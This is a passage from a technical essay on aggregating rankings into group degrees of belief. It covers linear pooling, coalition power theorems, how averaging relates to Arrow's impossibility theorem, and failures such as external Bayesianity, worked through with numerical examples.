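The two comparisons can even use different formulas. A construction that Dietrich and List use for nested agendas gives a over b the square of the weighted average, and gives b over a the remainder. If members with 65 per cent of the weight rank a above b, the degree for a over b is 0.65² ≈ 0.42, and the degree for b over a is 0.58. A hospital might want such a formula if a is a new drug and b the established one, because the new drug would need about 71 per cent of the weight to reach a degree of one half. The group is still certain whenever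 all its members are. The theorem rules out this formula if a third drug is added to the comparison.

### Should each pair stand alone?

Dietrich and List trace independence to Condorcet's idea that the collective view on an issue should depend only on individual views on that issue. They add that independence lets the group split a large task into small ones and prevents anyone from changing the collective degree for one proposition by adding other propositions to the agenda or removing them. If a judge on the grant panel from the first section moves one proposal in their ranking, the panel has to recalculate only the 17 of 153 pairs that include it.

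Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which a method without independence is sensitive to the agenda. Geometric pooling, in its simplest form, multiplies the individuals' probabilities for each possibility, takes a root and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, two people are each 50 per cent sure that it will not rain. If the possibilities are "rain" and "no rain", the pooled probability of no rain is also 50 per cent. But one person gives 1/6 to heavy rain and 1/3 to light rain, and the other gives the reverse. Splitting "rain" into these two possibilities raises the pooled probability of no rain to about 51 per cent, although neither person has changed their mind.

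With rankings, the effect can be much larger. Laplace's scores for three propositions were 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. A voter who ranks a, b, c gives a a lead of 6/18 over b. By moving c between them, the voter can raise that lead to 9/18 without changing their mind about a and b. Under linear pooling, the move leaves P(a over b) as it was. (A rule that picks a winner from the whole table may still respond to it.)

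However, where a judge ranks c may be evidence about how the other two proposals compare. A judge who puts one proposal first and another eighteenth is probably more reliable about that pair than a judge who puts them ninth and tenth, but both judges count as fully certain. Graded degrees of belief would help, since the first judge could submit 0.99 and the second 0.55.

A weighted average does not always combine what the judges know. Suppose one judge knows only that a is better than c, and spreads their probability equally over the rankings a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, a, c. This judge's degree of belief that a is better than b is 2/3. A second judge knows only that c is better than b, and spreads their probability equally over a, c, b; c, a, b; and c, b, a. This also gives 2/3 for a over b, so linear pooling returns 2/3 whatever the judges' weights. But if the judges shared what they know,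 they would be certain that a is better than b, because a is better than c and c is better than b.

No other formula that satisfies independence can handle this case properly. Two judges who both know only that a is better than c would also submit 2/3 each, and 2/3 would be right for them because neither could learn anything from the other. A method that uses only the degrees for a over b must give both panels the same answer. In their survey, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities instead when opinions rest on separate private information. Multiplying the first panel's probabilities for each ranking and rescaling them correctly gives all the probability to a, c, b. For the second panel, the three rankings with a above c keep equal probabilities, so the method correctly returns 2/3. Multiplication can give wrong results when shared information makes some rankings likelier than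 others, because it counts that information twice.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend independence by arguing that a group's probability for heads on a coin toss should not depend on what its members think about this year's global temperature. That is hard to dispute for unrelated propositions, but comparisons among the same alternatives are logically connected, as the two judges show. In *Part two*, Dietrich and List limit independence to basic propositions, partly because a person's beliefs about them do not derive from other beliefs. By that standard, many comparisons are not basic. The first judge's 2/3 for a over b came entirely from a belief about a and c, and a judge who grades every proposal and then sorts the grades derives all 153 comparisons from those grades.

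The objection is weaker if members share their evidence before they vote, as the grant panel did in its open discussion. It is also weak if the group wants a fair compromise rather than the best estimate, since members may reasonably insist that the group's position on a and b depend only on their votes on a and b.

### Agreement that nobody has stated

Plain consensus preservation is hard to object to. If every member states that a is certainly above b, a group that doubted this would not represent any member's stated view. Conditional consensus compatibility is stronger because it also protects beliefs that members might hold but have not revealed.

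Dietrich and List defend this as a precaution, arguing that if all the members may privately be certain of something, the group should not rule it out. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, adopt the stronger condition, consensus compatibility, in their version of the theorem for sentences of propositional logic. They also intend it to hold when members keep their beliefs to themselves. But the shared certainty may not exist, and one can reasonably ask why a merely possible agreement should restrict the group at all. Suppose one member is split equally between the rankings abc and cba, and another between acb and bca. Both submit 1/2 for every pair. The group must then leave room for certainty that b is in the middle, even though the second member is certain that it is not.

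For rankings, the proof does not need such agreements, because in every profile it uses, the submitted degrees already imply the relevant certainties. For example, if someone's degrees for b over a, c over b and a over c sum to 1, only the rankings b, c, a; c, a, b; and a, b, c can have positive probability. The theorem for the preference agenda therefore still holds if the condition covers only certainties that follow from what every member submits, and requires only that the group's degrees be compatible with them. Dietrich and List mention a weaker condition of this kind in passing, but do not use it in their theorems.

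Even an implied agreement can be a poor basis for a group's belief. In the running example, the three individuals disagree about every pair, but each is certain of his or her own ranking and therefore certain that the correct ranking is one of their three. The condition requires the group to share that certainty and give b, a, c zero probability. But if three judges disagree about every pair, at least two of them are wrong, and it would be no surprise if all three were. In *Part two*, Dietrich and List themselves warn that a consensus on a compound proposition can be "spurious" when people do not agree on its basis.

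How serious this is depends on what the numbers mean. If they are shares of support, the ranking b, a, c should get zero, because nobody supports it. If they are degrees of belief about a correct ranking, the group has good reason to give some probability to rankings that no member chose, and one premise of the argument for averaging fails.

### The closest compromise

Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, studies a way to arrive at averages without either condition. The group looks for the opinion that is closest, on average, to its members' opinions, and measures distance by squaring differences. In the running example, 65 per cent of the weight puts a over b at 1 and 35 per cent puts it at 0. A collective degree of t therefore has an average squared distance of

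0.65 × (1 − t)² + 0.35 × t².

This is 0.35 for t = 1 and 0.25 for t = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.2275 at t = 0.65, the weighted average. The same calculation works for every pair, and the resulting table is always coherent.

The argument depends on the choice of distance. Pettigrew shows that another common measure, the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, leads to arithmetic averages in one direction and geometric averages in the other. Geometric averages are useless for conflicting rankings. If one person with positive weight gives a comparison 0, its average is 0, so when two such people rank a pair in opposite orders, both comparisons get 0. If the group uses absolute rather than squared differences, the closest degree for each pair is 1 for the side with more weight. In the running example, this makes the group certain of a over b, b over c and c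 over a.

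## Does the argument for averaging hold when individuals submit only rankings?

The proof in the previous section uses cases in which group members submit degrees such as 0.1 or 0.7. In elections and on many panels, people submit only rankings, so every individual degree is 0 or 1. The argument still holds if the group accepts conditional consensus compatibility, because every step before Cauchy's equation also works with zeros and ones. But that condition was the most doubtful part of the argument. Older research in social choice theory does not assume it, and in that research the answer depends on the number of alternatives.

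### The power of a coalition

Barberà and Sonnenschein (1978), in *Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings*, studied methods that turn a profile of rankings into a probability distribution over rankings, so the resulting collective degrees are always coherent. They imposed independence, which here means that P(x over y) depends only on who ranks x above y, and the Pareto condition, which requires P(x over y) to be 1 if everyone ranks x above y. When individuals submit rankings, the Pareto condition is the same as consensus preservation.

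A coalition is any set of individuals. Its power over a pair is the degree P(x over y) that results when all its members rank x above y and everyone else ranks y above x. In the running example, linear pooling gives the coalition of the first and third individuals a power of 0.65.

Barberà and Sonnenschein proved that with three or more alternatives, a coalition has the same power over every pair. Sato and Yamamoto (2009), in *A Study on Linear Inequality Representation of Social Welfare Functions*, give a short proof based on the triangle inequalities. Suppose the members of a coalition S rank a, b, c and everyone else ranks b, c, a. Everyone puts b above c, so the group is certain of that comparison. Any ranking with positive probability that has a above b therefore also has a above c, so P(a over b) is at most P(a over c). Exactly the members of S favour a in both comparisons, so their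 power over the first pair is no greater than their power over the second. Exchanging b and c in the profile gives the reverse inequality, so the two powers are equal. A similar argument, in which the others rank c, a, b, covers pairs that share their lower alternative, and a chain of such pairs links any two comparisons.

We can therefore write μ(S) for the power of S without mentioning a pair. The whole group has power 1. Since P(x over y) and P(y over x) sum to 1, the power of S and the power of everyone outside S also sum to 1. The theorem adds that power is subadditive, which means that for any two coalitions S and T,

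μ(S or T) ≤ μ(S) + μ(T),

where "S or T" contains everyone who belongs to at least one of them. The following profile shows why.

| Individuals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| in both S and T | c, b, a |
| in S only | b, c, a |
| in T only | c, a, b |
| in neither | a, b, c |

The people who rank b above a are the members of S, those who rank c above b are the members of T, and those who rank c above a are the members of S or T. Any ranking with c above a must have b above a, c above b, or both. The probability that c ranks above a therefore cannot exceed the probability that b ranks above a plus the probability that c ranks above b, which is the earlier inequality.

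Subadditivity rules out majority voting. If three people decide each pair by majority, any two have power 1 and each alone has power 0, so two people together have more power than the sum of their separate powers. The squaring formula from the earlier sections fails for the same reason. With three equal voters, it gives one person a power of 1/5 and two people a power of 4/5. A method that satisfies both conditions cannot exaggerate the larger side's lead in this way, but the conditions so far still allow it to shrink that lead.

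### Why six alternatives are enough

McLennan (1980), in *Randomized preference aggregation*, proved that power is additive when there are enough alternatives, meaning that the combined power of two coalitions with no members in common is the sum of their separate powers. Sato and Yamamoto give the threshold as six. The proof below uses the six alternatives a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃, which an earlier section used to construct a table that satisfies every triangle inequality but is incoherent.

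Divide the individuals into three groups in any way. By subadditivity, the powers of the three groups sum to at least 1, because together the groups contain everyone. To show that the sum is also at most 1, suppose the groups submit these rankings:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | b₂, b₃, a₁, b₁, a₂, a₃ |
| 2 | b₁, b₃, a₂, b₂, a₁, a₃ |
| 3 | b₁, b₂, a₃, b₃, a₁, a₂ |

Everyone places each b above the two a's with a different subscript. By the Pareto condition, the group is certain of these six comparisons. As the earlier section showed, the events "a₁ above b₁", "a₂ above b₂" and "a₃ above b₃" then exclude one another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. Only group 1 ranks a₁ above b₁, only group 2 ranks a₂ above b₂, and only group 3 ranks a₃ above b₃. The three probabilities are therefore the powers of the three groups. (If there are more than six alternatives, everyone can put the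 others at the bottom in the same order.)

So the three powers sum to exactly 1. Groups 1 and 2 together have whatever power group 3 lacks, which gives

μ(1 and 2) = 1 − μ(3) = μ(1) + μ(2).

This holds for any two coalitions without common members, since everyone else can form the third group. Adding individuals one at a time then shows that a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. If wᵢ is individual i's power, the collective degree P(x over y) is the sum of wᵢ over everyone who ranks x above y, which is linear pooling. The argument uses only independence and agreement on comparisons that everybody submits.

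With only two individuals, three alternatives, rather than six, are enough to ensure that every permitted method is linear. Neutrality among pairs already holds with three alternatives, and the two individuals' powers sum to 1 by the complement rule.

The theorem determines the collective degrees but not the probability of each complete ranking. Sprumont says that the two conditions "essentially characterize" random dictatorship, in which the group draws an individual with probability equal to their weight and adopts their ranking. The word "essentially" matters because different distributions over rankings can yield the same degrees. If two people with equal weights rank a, b, c and c, b, a, random dictatorship gives each ranking probability 1/2. In an example from Sato and Yamamoto, another method gives probability 1/4 to each of abc, cba, acb and bca, so half the probability goes to rankings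 that neither person submitted.

### Three, four or five alternatives

With fewer than six alternatives and at least three individuals, there are methods other than averaging. The simplest gives a comparison degree 1 if everyone accepts it, degree 0 if everyone rejects it, and degree 1/2 otherwise. This method satisfies independence and the Pareto condition, but the powers it gives to groups are not additive. With three people, each has power 1/2, but any two together also have power 1/2, not 1.

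In the running example, the three individuals do not all agree on any comparison, so this rule returns 1/2 for every pair. If the third individual moves c to the bottom, everyone ranks b above c. The degree for b over c becomes 1, while those for a over b and a over c stay at 1/2. Splitting the probability equally between the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a yields these degrees.

Two rankings are always enough when there are at most five alternatives. The comparisons on which everyone agrees form a partial order, meaning that they are transitive but may leave some pairs undecided. In 1951, Toshio Hiraguchi proved a bound which implies that, for every partial order on at most five elements, there are two rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons in the partial order and disagree on all the rest. A fair coin toss between these two rankings gives every unanimous comparison a degree of 1 and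 every disputed pair 1/2.

The construction fails with six alternatives. Applied to the three groups' rankings in the table above, the rule produces the same incoherent table as in the earlier section, where three mutually exclusive events each get 1/2. Sato and Yamamoto use this rule to show that a method can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not correspond to any distribution over rankings.

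With fewer than six alternatives, we can describe all the permitted methods. In the 2006 version of their study, Sato and Yamamoto show that the complement rule and subadditivity together are equivalent to the triangle inequalities, provided the whole group has power 1. In any profile, everyone rejects at least one of "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", because nobody can accept all three. By subadditivity, the powers of the three coalitions that reject these comparisons therefore sum to at least 1, so the three cyclic degrees sum to at most 2. The same argument for the reverse cycle gives the lower bound. Dridi proved that the triangle inequalities guarantee coherence for up to five alternatives, so any assignment of powers with these properties is permitted in those cases.

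For three individuals, the separate powers must sum to at least 1, and no two may sum to more than 1. Every set of powers that meets these requirements is a mixture of linear pooling and the rule that assigns 1/2 to every disputed pair. If the powers sum to T, the second rule's share of the mixture is 2(T − 1).

An equal mixture with the running example's weights gives the individuals powers of 0.45, 0.425 and 0.375, which sum to 1.25. The collective degrees change as follows.

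| Method | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Disputed pairs get 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal mixture | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.55 |

On its own, the rule that gives disputed pairs 1/2 is a poor one. It gives the same degree whether seven judges split six to one or four to three, and a single dissenter can lower a degree from 1 to 1/2. Requiring that extra support always raise a degree would exclude this rule but not the mixture, in which each individual who changes sides moves the degree. The mixture also has some appeal for a cautious group that wants to keep disputed comparisons closer to 1/2.

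With six alternatives, the equal mixture fails because the three powers sum to 1.25 and would have to sum to 1. Any other mixture also fails, however small the second rule's share. A panel that ranks 18 proposals therefore has to use linear pooling if it accepts the two conditions. Three friends choosing between the coast, the mountains and a city can accept both conditions and still use a different rule.

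If the friends want one formula for lists of any length, it has to be linear even for lists below the threshold. They could add three more destinations, and independence would prevent the additions from changing the degrees for the original three. The formula has to be linear for the longer list, so its degrees for the original three are weighted averages as well. The friends can use a nonlinear formula only if they accept a special formula for short lists.

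### Other ways to move the threshold

The theorem concerns pairs, whereas Pattanaik and Peleg (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, studied rules that give the probability of choosing each alternative from any available set. Their independence condition is stronger because it applies to sets of every size, requiring that the probabilities for a set depend only on how people rank its members. They also require that an alternative have zero probability of being chosen if everyone prefers another available one, and that adding alternatives never increase the probability of choosing one already available.

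Pattanaik and Peleg show that with at least four alternatives, these conditions lead to random dictatorship for every set that leaves out at least one alternative. The group's chance of choosing x over y from a pair is then the total weight of the people who prefer x. A group of three or more people that assigns 1/2 to disputed pairs therefore cannot extend its rule to larger sets while satisfying all these conditions, even with only four alternatives. The result with this lower threshold relies on the stronger independence condition, and on conditions on choice that a group interested only in comparisons may not need.

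A change in the opposite direction removes the threshold. *Distribution of power and social utility under nonadditive aggregation rules* replaces probabilities with Choquet capacities. A capacity can give the union of mutually exclusive events a number other than the sum of their numbers, but it can't give an event a lower number than any event it contains. Three mutually exclusive events can therefore each get 1/2, so McLennan's argument no longer applies. But the collective degrees then no longer have to come from a probability distribution over rankings, so this change doesn't help a group that wants a coherent degree of belief.

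### Individuals with degrees of belief

Suppose individuals may submit any coherent degrees, and the group accepts independence and plain consensus preservation. Dietrich and List show that the group must apply the same formula, D, to every comparison when there are at least three alternatives. But their theorem that the formula must be linear does not cover comparisons, because the preference agenda is not partitional. The previous section therefore left open whether D must be linear, and the same two profiles settle that question.

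With six alternatives, one can prove linearity all the same. Let x, y and z be lists of individual degrees that sum to 1 for each individual. If individual i divides these probabilities among b, c, a; c, a, b; and a, b, c, as in the previous section's proof, the collective degrees for b over a, c over b and a over c are D(x), D(y) and D(z). Every ranking satisfies at least one of these three comparisons, so

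D(x) + D(y) + D(z) ≥ 1.

Now suppose that individual i instead gives the same three probabilities to the rankings of groups 1, 2 and 3 in the table of six alternatives. All three rankings contain the six comparisons that put a b above an a with a different subscript. Every individual is therefore certain of those comparisons, and so is the group. The degrees for a₁ over b₁, a₂ over b₂ and a₃ over b₃ are again D(x), D(y) and D(z), but this time the three events exclude one another, so

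D(x) + D(y) + D(z) ≤ 1.

The sum is therefore 1. The proof in the previous section needed conditional consensus compatibility to reach this equation. The rest of that proof, including the step with Cauchy's equation, applies unchanged and shows that D is a weighted average. So with six or more alternatives, independence and plain consensus preservation are enough, and the group does not have to preserve agreements that its members may never have held.

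For three, four or five alternatives, the earlier counterexample still works. The group gives a comparison degree 1 if every individual is certain of it, 0 if every individual is certain of its opposite, and 1/2 otherwise. The shared certainties form a partial order, so two rankings again suffice. The counterexample needs only two individuals. If both are 90 per cent confident that a is better than b, the rule assigns degree 1/2 to a over b, which consensus preservation allows. A group could exclude the rule by requiring itself to adopt any degree that all its members share, but that is a stronger requirement than consensus preservation.

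The rule violates conditional consensus compatibility. In the running example, it makes the cyclic degrees sum to 1.5, so it must give half the probability to rankings that none of the three individuals holds. That counts against the rule if the degrees are shares of support, but not necessarily if they are beliefs about a correct ranking.

The counterexample also shows that even-number negatability, a condition from the theory of yes-or-no judgements, is too weak to guarantee linear pooling. Dietrich and List knew that a partitional agenda was a stronger requirement than necessary and thought that this condition might be the right replacement. An agenda meets it if some minimal set of conflicting propositions becomes consistent when one negates an even number of them. The preference agenda meets the condition with three alternatives. For example, "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" conflict,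 but negating the first two leaves the ranking c, b, a. Yet the rule that gives disputed pairs 1/2 is not linear.

### Without the Pareto condition

Nandeibam (2003), in *A reexamination of additivity of power in randomized social preference*, derives additive power from non-imposition and monotonicity instead of the Pareto condition. In their simplest pairwise form, non-imposition requires that for every comparison, some profile makes the group certain of it, and monotonicity requires that extra support for a comparison never lowers the group's degree of belief in it.

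Under independence, these pairwise versions imply the Pareto condition. If a profile makes the group certain that x is above y, and everyone who disagrees then changes sides, monotonicity keeps the group's degree of belief at 1. The group is therefore certain whenever everyone ranks x above y. But the rule that gives disputed pairs 1/2 also satisfies both versions. With three to five alternatives, additivity therefore requires stronger forms of the conditions, which need a separate defence.

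A group can also have a well-defined distribution of power without respecting unanimity. Suppose it draws an individual at random and adopts the reverse of that person's ranking. When everyone ranks a above b, the group is certain that b ranks above a, but each coalition has the same power over every pair, namely the total weight of the people outside it. Independence alone does not guarantee such a distribution. If the group adopts the ranking a, b, c whatever its members submit, every coalition has power 1 when it supports a over b and power 0 when it supports b over a.

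## How does averaging avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about methods that turn every profile of rankings into a single ranking for the group. He proved that any such method has a dictator if it meets conditions closely resembling those of the last two sections. Linear pooling meets the counterparts of his conditions without a dictator because its output is a table of degrees, which need not be a ranking.

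### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose at least two people rank at least three alternatives, without ties. A method that satisfies the four conditions in the middle column below always has a dictator, an individual whose ranking the group adopts whatever the others submit. (Arrow also allowed ties, in which case the group follows all the dictator's strict preferences.)

| Condition | Arrow | Pooling |
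|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method accepts every profile of rankings. | The method accepts every profile of coherent degrees. |
| Collective rationality | The output is a ranking. | The output is a coherent table. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y. | P(x over y) depends only on the individual degrees for x over y. |
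| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group. | If everyone is certain that x is above y, so is the group. |

Dietrich and List (2017) make this comparison and note that the first two conditions are part of their definition of a pooling function. The last condition in the right-hand column is consensus preservation. Their linearity theorem for rankings uses a stronger condition, conditional consensus compatibility, so averaging satisfies a stricter requirement than Arrow's.

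Averaging avoids the theorem by giving up collective rationality, the requirement that the group's output be a ranking. The three individuals in the running example submit ordinary rankings, as in Arrow's framework, but the group's degrees of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60 are not a ranking. Other methods give up different conditions. List explains in *Social Choice Theory* that the Borda count, which adds up points for each position in a ranking, gives up independence. Majority voting on pairs can produce a ranking if the group gives up universal domain. For example, it works for an odd number of voters choosing among tax rates if each voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it.

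The coalition powers from the previous section give a short proof of Arrow's theorem. A coalition's power is the group's degree of belief in x over y when exactly its members rank x above y. Arrow's theorem requires the group to produce a single ranking, which is equivalent to a probability distribution with all its weight on that ranking. The earlier results about powers therefore still apply, but every power must be 0 or 1.

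By subadditivity, the individuals' separate powers sum to at least 1, the power of the whole group. At least one person, say Ann, must therefore have power 1, and everyone else together has power 0. Any coalition that includes Ann makes up the whole group when combined with the people other than Ann, so the two powers sum to at least 1. Since the people other than Ann have power 0, the coalition has power 1, and Ann's side wins on every pair.

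The proof needs only three alternatives, whereas the theorem that power is additive needed six. Arrow requires the collective result to be a ranking, which immediately excludes the rule that assigns a degree of belief of 1/2 to disputed pairs.

### One theorem for degrees and for yes-or-no answers

Dietrich and List (2010) brought the positive and negative results together in *The aggregation of propositional attitudes*. They treated a ranking as yes-or-no answers to propositions such as "a ranks above b", so they could apply the same conditions to probabilities, rankings and judgements on other propositions. In the 2017 version of the theorem, independence and conditional consensus compatibility imply linear pooling on every non-simple agenda, whether the permitted values are all the numbers from 0 to 1 or only 0 and 1.

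If collective degrees of belief can only be 0 or 1, the only possible weighted averages are those that give one person all the weight. Suppose one individual ranks x above y and everyone else ranks y above x. The average for x over y is then that individual's weight, which must therefore be 0 or 1. The same is true for everyone, and because the weights sum to 1, exactly one person has a weight of 1.

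In the running example, the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give a over b a degree of 0.65, which a group limited to degrees of 0 and 1 cannot report. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the degrees for a over b, b over c and c over a are 1, 1 and 0, which is the first individual's ranking. Giving all the weight to the second or third individual likewise produces that person's ranking. In the cube from the second section, Arrow allows the group to choose only the six corners that are rankings, and a mixture of different corners is never a corner.

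Yes-or-no judgements on other subjects have the same problem. Dietrich and List (2023) give an example with two propositions and their conjunction in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*. Suppose three judges consider whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both claims, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim but rejects their conjunction, so the majority's verdicts contradict one another. The averages are 2/3 for each claim and 1/3 for the conjunction, which are coherent because they result from giving each judge's set of verdicts probability 1/3.

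The unified theorem does not match Arrow's exactly because its consensus condition is stronger than weak Pareto. For degrees of belief, the plain condition is enough only with six or more alternatives (see the previous section).

Allowing individuals to submit degrees would not help if the group still had to answer 0 or 1. With three or more alternatives, independence and consensus preservation require the group to apply the same formula to every comparison. If everyone submits 1/2 for a over b, they also submit 1/2 for b over a, so the group must give both comparisons the same number. The two numbers must sum to 1, so both are 1/2, but the group can only report 0 or 1. Even dictatorship fails here, because the dictator may be undecided.

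Expressing the collective output in degrees of belief does not remove every impossibility either. In their 2023 paper, Dietrich and List say that a person can manipulate a collective probability if misreporting their own opinion moves that probability towards what they really think. They prove that every method that adopts unanimous opinions is either dictatorial or open to manipulation on a full algebra that contains more than a single uncertain proposition and its negation.

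The same happens with pooled comparisons. When the first individual's degree of belief that a ranks above b was 0.7, the group's was 0.53. By claiming to be certain, that person could have raised the group's degree to 0.65, much closer to their own. People who are limited to rankings cannot exaggerate in this way, since their degrees are already 0 or 1.

### Why graded preferences did not always help

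Long before 2017, economists working on fuzzy preferences replaced the group's ranking with degrees, but their results often still involved dictators or vetoes. Dietrich and List explain that this literature usually does not require degrees to be probabilistically coherent and instead uses other versions of transitivity, some of which averaging violates.

The best-known version, max-min transitivity, requires the degree for a over c to be at least as high as the lower of the degrees for a over b and b over c. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, show that averaging with equal weights, which they call the proportional rule, can violate it. The weights in the running example also violate it. The degrees for a over b and b over c are 0.65 and 0.75, so the degree for a over c should be at least 0.65, but it is only 0.40. This happens because different people support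 the two premises, and only the first individual supports both.

A more general approach starts with a formula for the degree of "A and B", given the degrees of A and B. Logicians call such a formula a triangular norm if it meets a few conditions, for example that the order of A and B doesn't matter. Transitivity then requires the degree of the conclusion to be at least the degree that the formula gives for both premises together.

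| Formula for "A and B" | Lowest permitted degree for a over c | Does 0.40 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The lower of the two degrees | 0.65 | No |
| Their product | 0.4875 | No |
| Their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.40 | Yes |

The last formula gives Łukasiewicz transitivity, which is the triangle inequality from the second section in another form, so every weighted average of rankings satisfies it. With six or more alternatives, the condition is weaker than coherence.

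Duddy and Piggins found that much depends on whether two positive degrees can combine to 0. They can under the Łukasiewicz formula, which combines 0.25 and 0.35 to 0, but not under the first two formulas in the table. Suppose the individuals with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 now submit the rankings c, b, a; b, c, a; and c, a, b, respectively. Only the third puts a above b, so a over b gets 0.25, and only the second puts b above c, so b over c gets 0.35. Everyone puts c above a, so a over c gets 0. If two positive degrees had to combine to a positive degree, the group would have to give some support to a over c, even though all its members reject it.

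To avoid this, either the second or the third individual must have no power alone. By the same argument, at least one of any two coalitions without common members must have no power. A coalition and the people outside it therefore cannot both have positive power. If opposite degrees sum to 1, one side must then have power 1 and the other 0. All the degrees are then 0 or 1, and one individual is a dictator, as in Arrow's theorem.

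Duddy and Piggins prove a more general result that also allows opposite degrees to sum to more than 1. Without a lower limit on that sum, there may be several individuals who can each reduce to 0 the degree of any comparison they oppose. In *Many-valued judgment aggregation* (2013), Duddy and Piggins draw a similar boundary for graded judgements on other propositions.

Averaging passes only under formulas that can combine positive degrees to 0, but not under all of them. For example, it fails under the nilpotent minimum, which gives the lower of two degrees if they sum to more than 1, and otherwise 0. In the original running example, this formula would again require 0.65 for a over c.

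A version of transitivity can lead to vetoes even if it is weak in some respects. In 1986, Barrett, Pattanaik and Salles required only that if the degrees for x over y and y over z are both positive, the degree for x over z is positive too. Duddy and Piggins object that this allows a degree of 0.01 for x over z even when the other two degrees are 1. Coherence would require a degree of 1 in that case, but it allows 0 when the first two comparisons have only minority support.

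### Does a table of degrees answer Arrow's question?

Arrow wanted a ranking from which a group could choose, and a critic can reply that averaging only postpones the problem of producing one. The three friends deciding between the coast, the mountains and a city still have to choose a destination. If they convert the degrees into a ranking by looking at each pair separately, the whole procedure satisfies independence. If it also respects unanimity and always gives a ranking, it is dictatorial by Arrow's theorem. To avoid this, the friends must use several degrees at once, accept a less complete answer or draw lots, and each option has difficulties.

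Duddy and Piggins defend the less complete answer by arguing that a group's preferences may well be incomplete. They cite Robert Aumann's view that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even for one person. If a group had no preference on any disputed pair, a single dissenter among a hundred people would be enough to prevent a group preference. Averaging with equal weights instead gives the majority's comparison a degree of 0.99. The dissenter keeps the degree below 1 without reducing it to 0, which Duddy and Piggins call "soft" incompleteness.

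Their defence works when a group needs an assessment and can leave the choice to someone else. A hospital that asks a panel whether a new drug is better than the old one can weigh a degree of belief of 0.65 against the difference in price, without needing a ranking of every drug on the market. But the friends have to choose a holiday, and a degree of belief does not make that choice for them. Dietrich and List say that their escape from Arrow's theorem may be practical only in special contexts.

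### What if there is no correct ranking?

Interpreting the averages as degrees of belief does not avoid Arrow's theorem when the question has no correct answer, and Arrow was mainly concerned with people's tastes and values. He wanted collective preferences to be rational so that society could choose its best option.

But Arrow's theorem also applies to other orderings. List mentions work that applies it to choosing between scientific theories and to combining different kinds of evidence. If the rankings being combined order hypotheses by how likely they are to be true, a correct answer exists and the belief reading makes sense. So averaging is a better answer to Arrow's theorem in some of its later applications than in the one he intended.

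The share-of-support reading works for tastes, but on this reading coherence does not show that the friends have a rational preference as a group. Their degrees are coherent because they come from counting people with consistent rankings. The vague-preference reading does give the group a preference, but only by treating several decided people as one person who is torn.

### Do the weights compare people?

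Arrow excluded how strongly people prefer things because he saw no way to compare strengths of preference between people. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Linear pooling may seem to break this rule because it adds numbers from different people.

Pooling rankings does not use information about how strongly people hold their preferences. If one friend enjoyed every destination ten times as much, that friend's ranking would stay the same, and so would the pooled table. Pooling therefore satisfies List's formal version of Arrow's restriction, which says that profiles with the same ordinal information must lead to the same output. The weights determine how much say each person has. Arrow's framework allows unequal say, which is why Arrow needed a separate condition to exclude dictatorship, the most unequal case. The group still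 has to justify its weights, including equal ones, and a mild preference with weight 0.40 will outweigh an intense one with weight 0.35.

Degrees of belief are also comparable between judges, but for a different reason. They share a scale that runs from certainty that a claim is false to certainty that it is true, so a confidence of 0.7 means the same for two judges. Utilities have no such common scale without further assumptions.

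The objection is much stronger against vague preferences. If two friends each prefer the coast to degree 0.7, averaging treats their preferences as equally strong, which is close to the kind of comparison Arrow rejected. A group willing to compare strengths of preference might also do better without pooled degrees. List notes that ranking the alternatives by total welfare satisfies the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions if gains and losses in welfare are comparable between people. This would give the friends a complete ranking, perhaps with ties.

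## Which reasonable requirements does linear pooling fail?

The conditions discussed so far concern opinions at a single moment. But a group may learn something after pooling, and its members may have views about how one comparison bears on another. Linear pooling can handle both badly, and it can also preserve agreements that there is little reason to keep.

### Learning before and after pooling

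Suppose two experts with equal weights compare three drugs, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first believes to degree 0.8 that *a* is better than *b* and, assuming it is, believes to degree 0.9 that *b* is better than *c*. The second expert's corresponding degrees are 0.2 and 0.3. A trial then shows that *a* is better than *b*.

According to Bayes' rule, the experts should now adopt their conditional degrees for b over c, given a over b. Each expert's conditional degree is their earlier probability of both comparisons divided by their earlier probability of a over b. The experts' new degrees for b over c are 0.9 and 0.3, and the pooled degree is 0.60.

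But the group could have pooled before the trial. The experts gave the ranking a, b, c probabilities of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which average 0.39. Their average probability for a over b was 0.5. If the group applies Bayes' rule to these averages, its new degree of belief that b ranks over c is 0.39 / 0.5 = 0.78.

External Bayesianity is the requirement that both orders give the same result. Elkin and Pettigrew present a 1964 theorem by Albert Madansky that linear pooling of two opinions meets this requirement only if one person has all the weight, the two agree on how probable the news was, or they agree on what would follow from it. This is because the gap between the two results equals the product of their weights, multiplied by their disagreement about the news and their disagreement about what follows, and divided by the pooled degree for the news. Here the gap is 0.5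 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.18.

Dietrich and List point out that someone who controls the release of information can exploit the gap. The maker of drug b would prefer the trial results to come out after the experts have pooled. Elkin and Pettigrew add a legal example, in which a company's board is liable if it assigned a probability above some threshold to a product causing harm. With a threshold of 0.7 and the figures above, the board would be liable under one order of calculation but not the other.

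### Changing the weights

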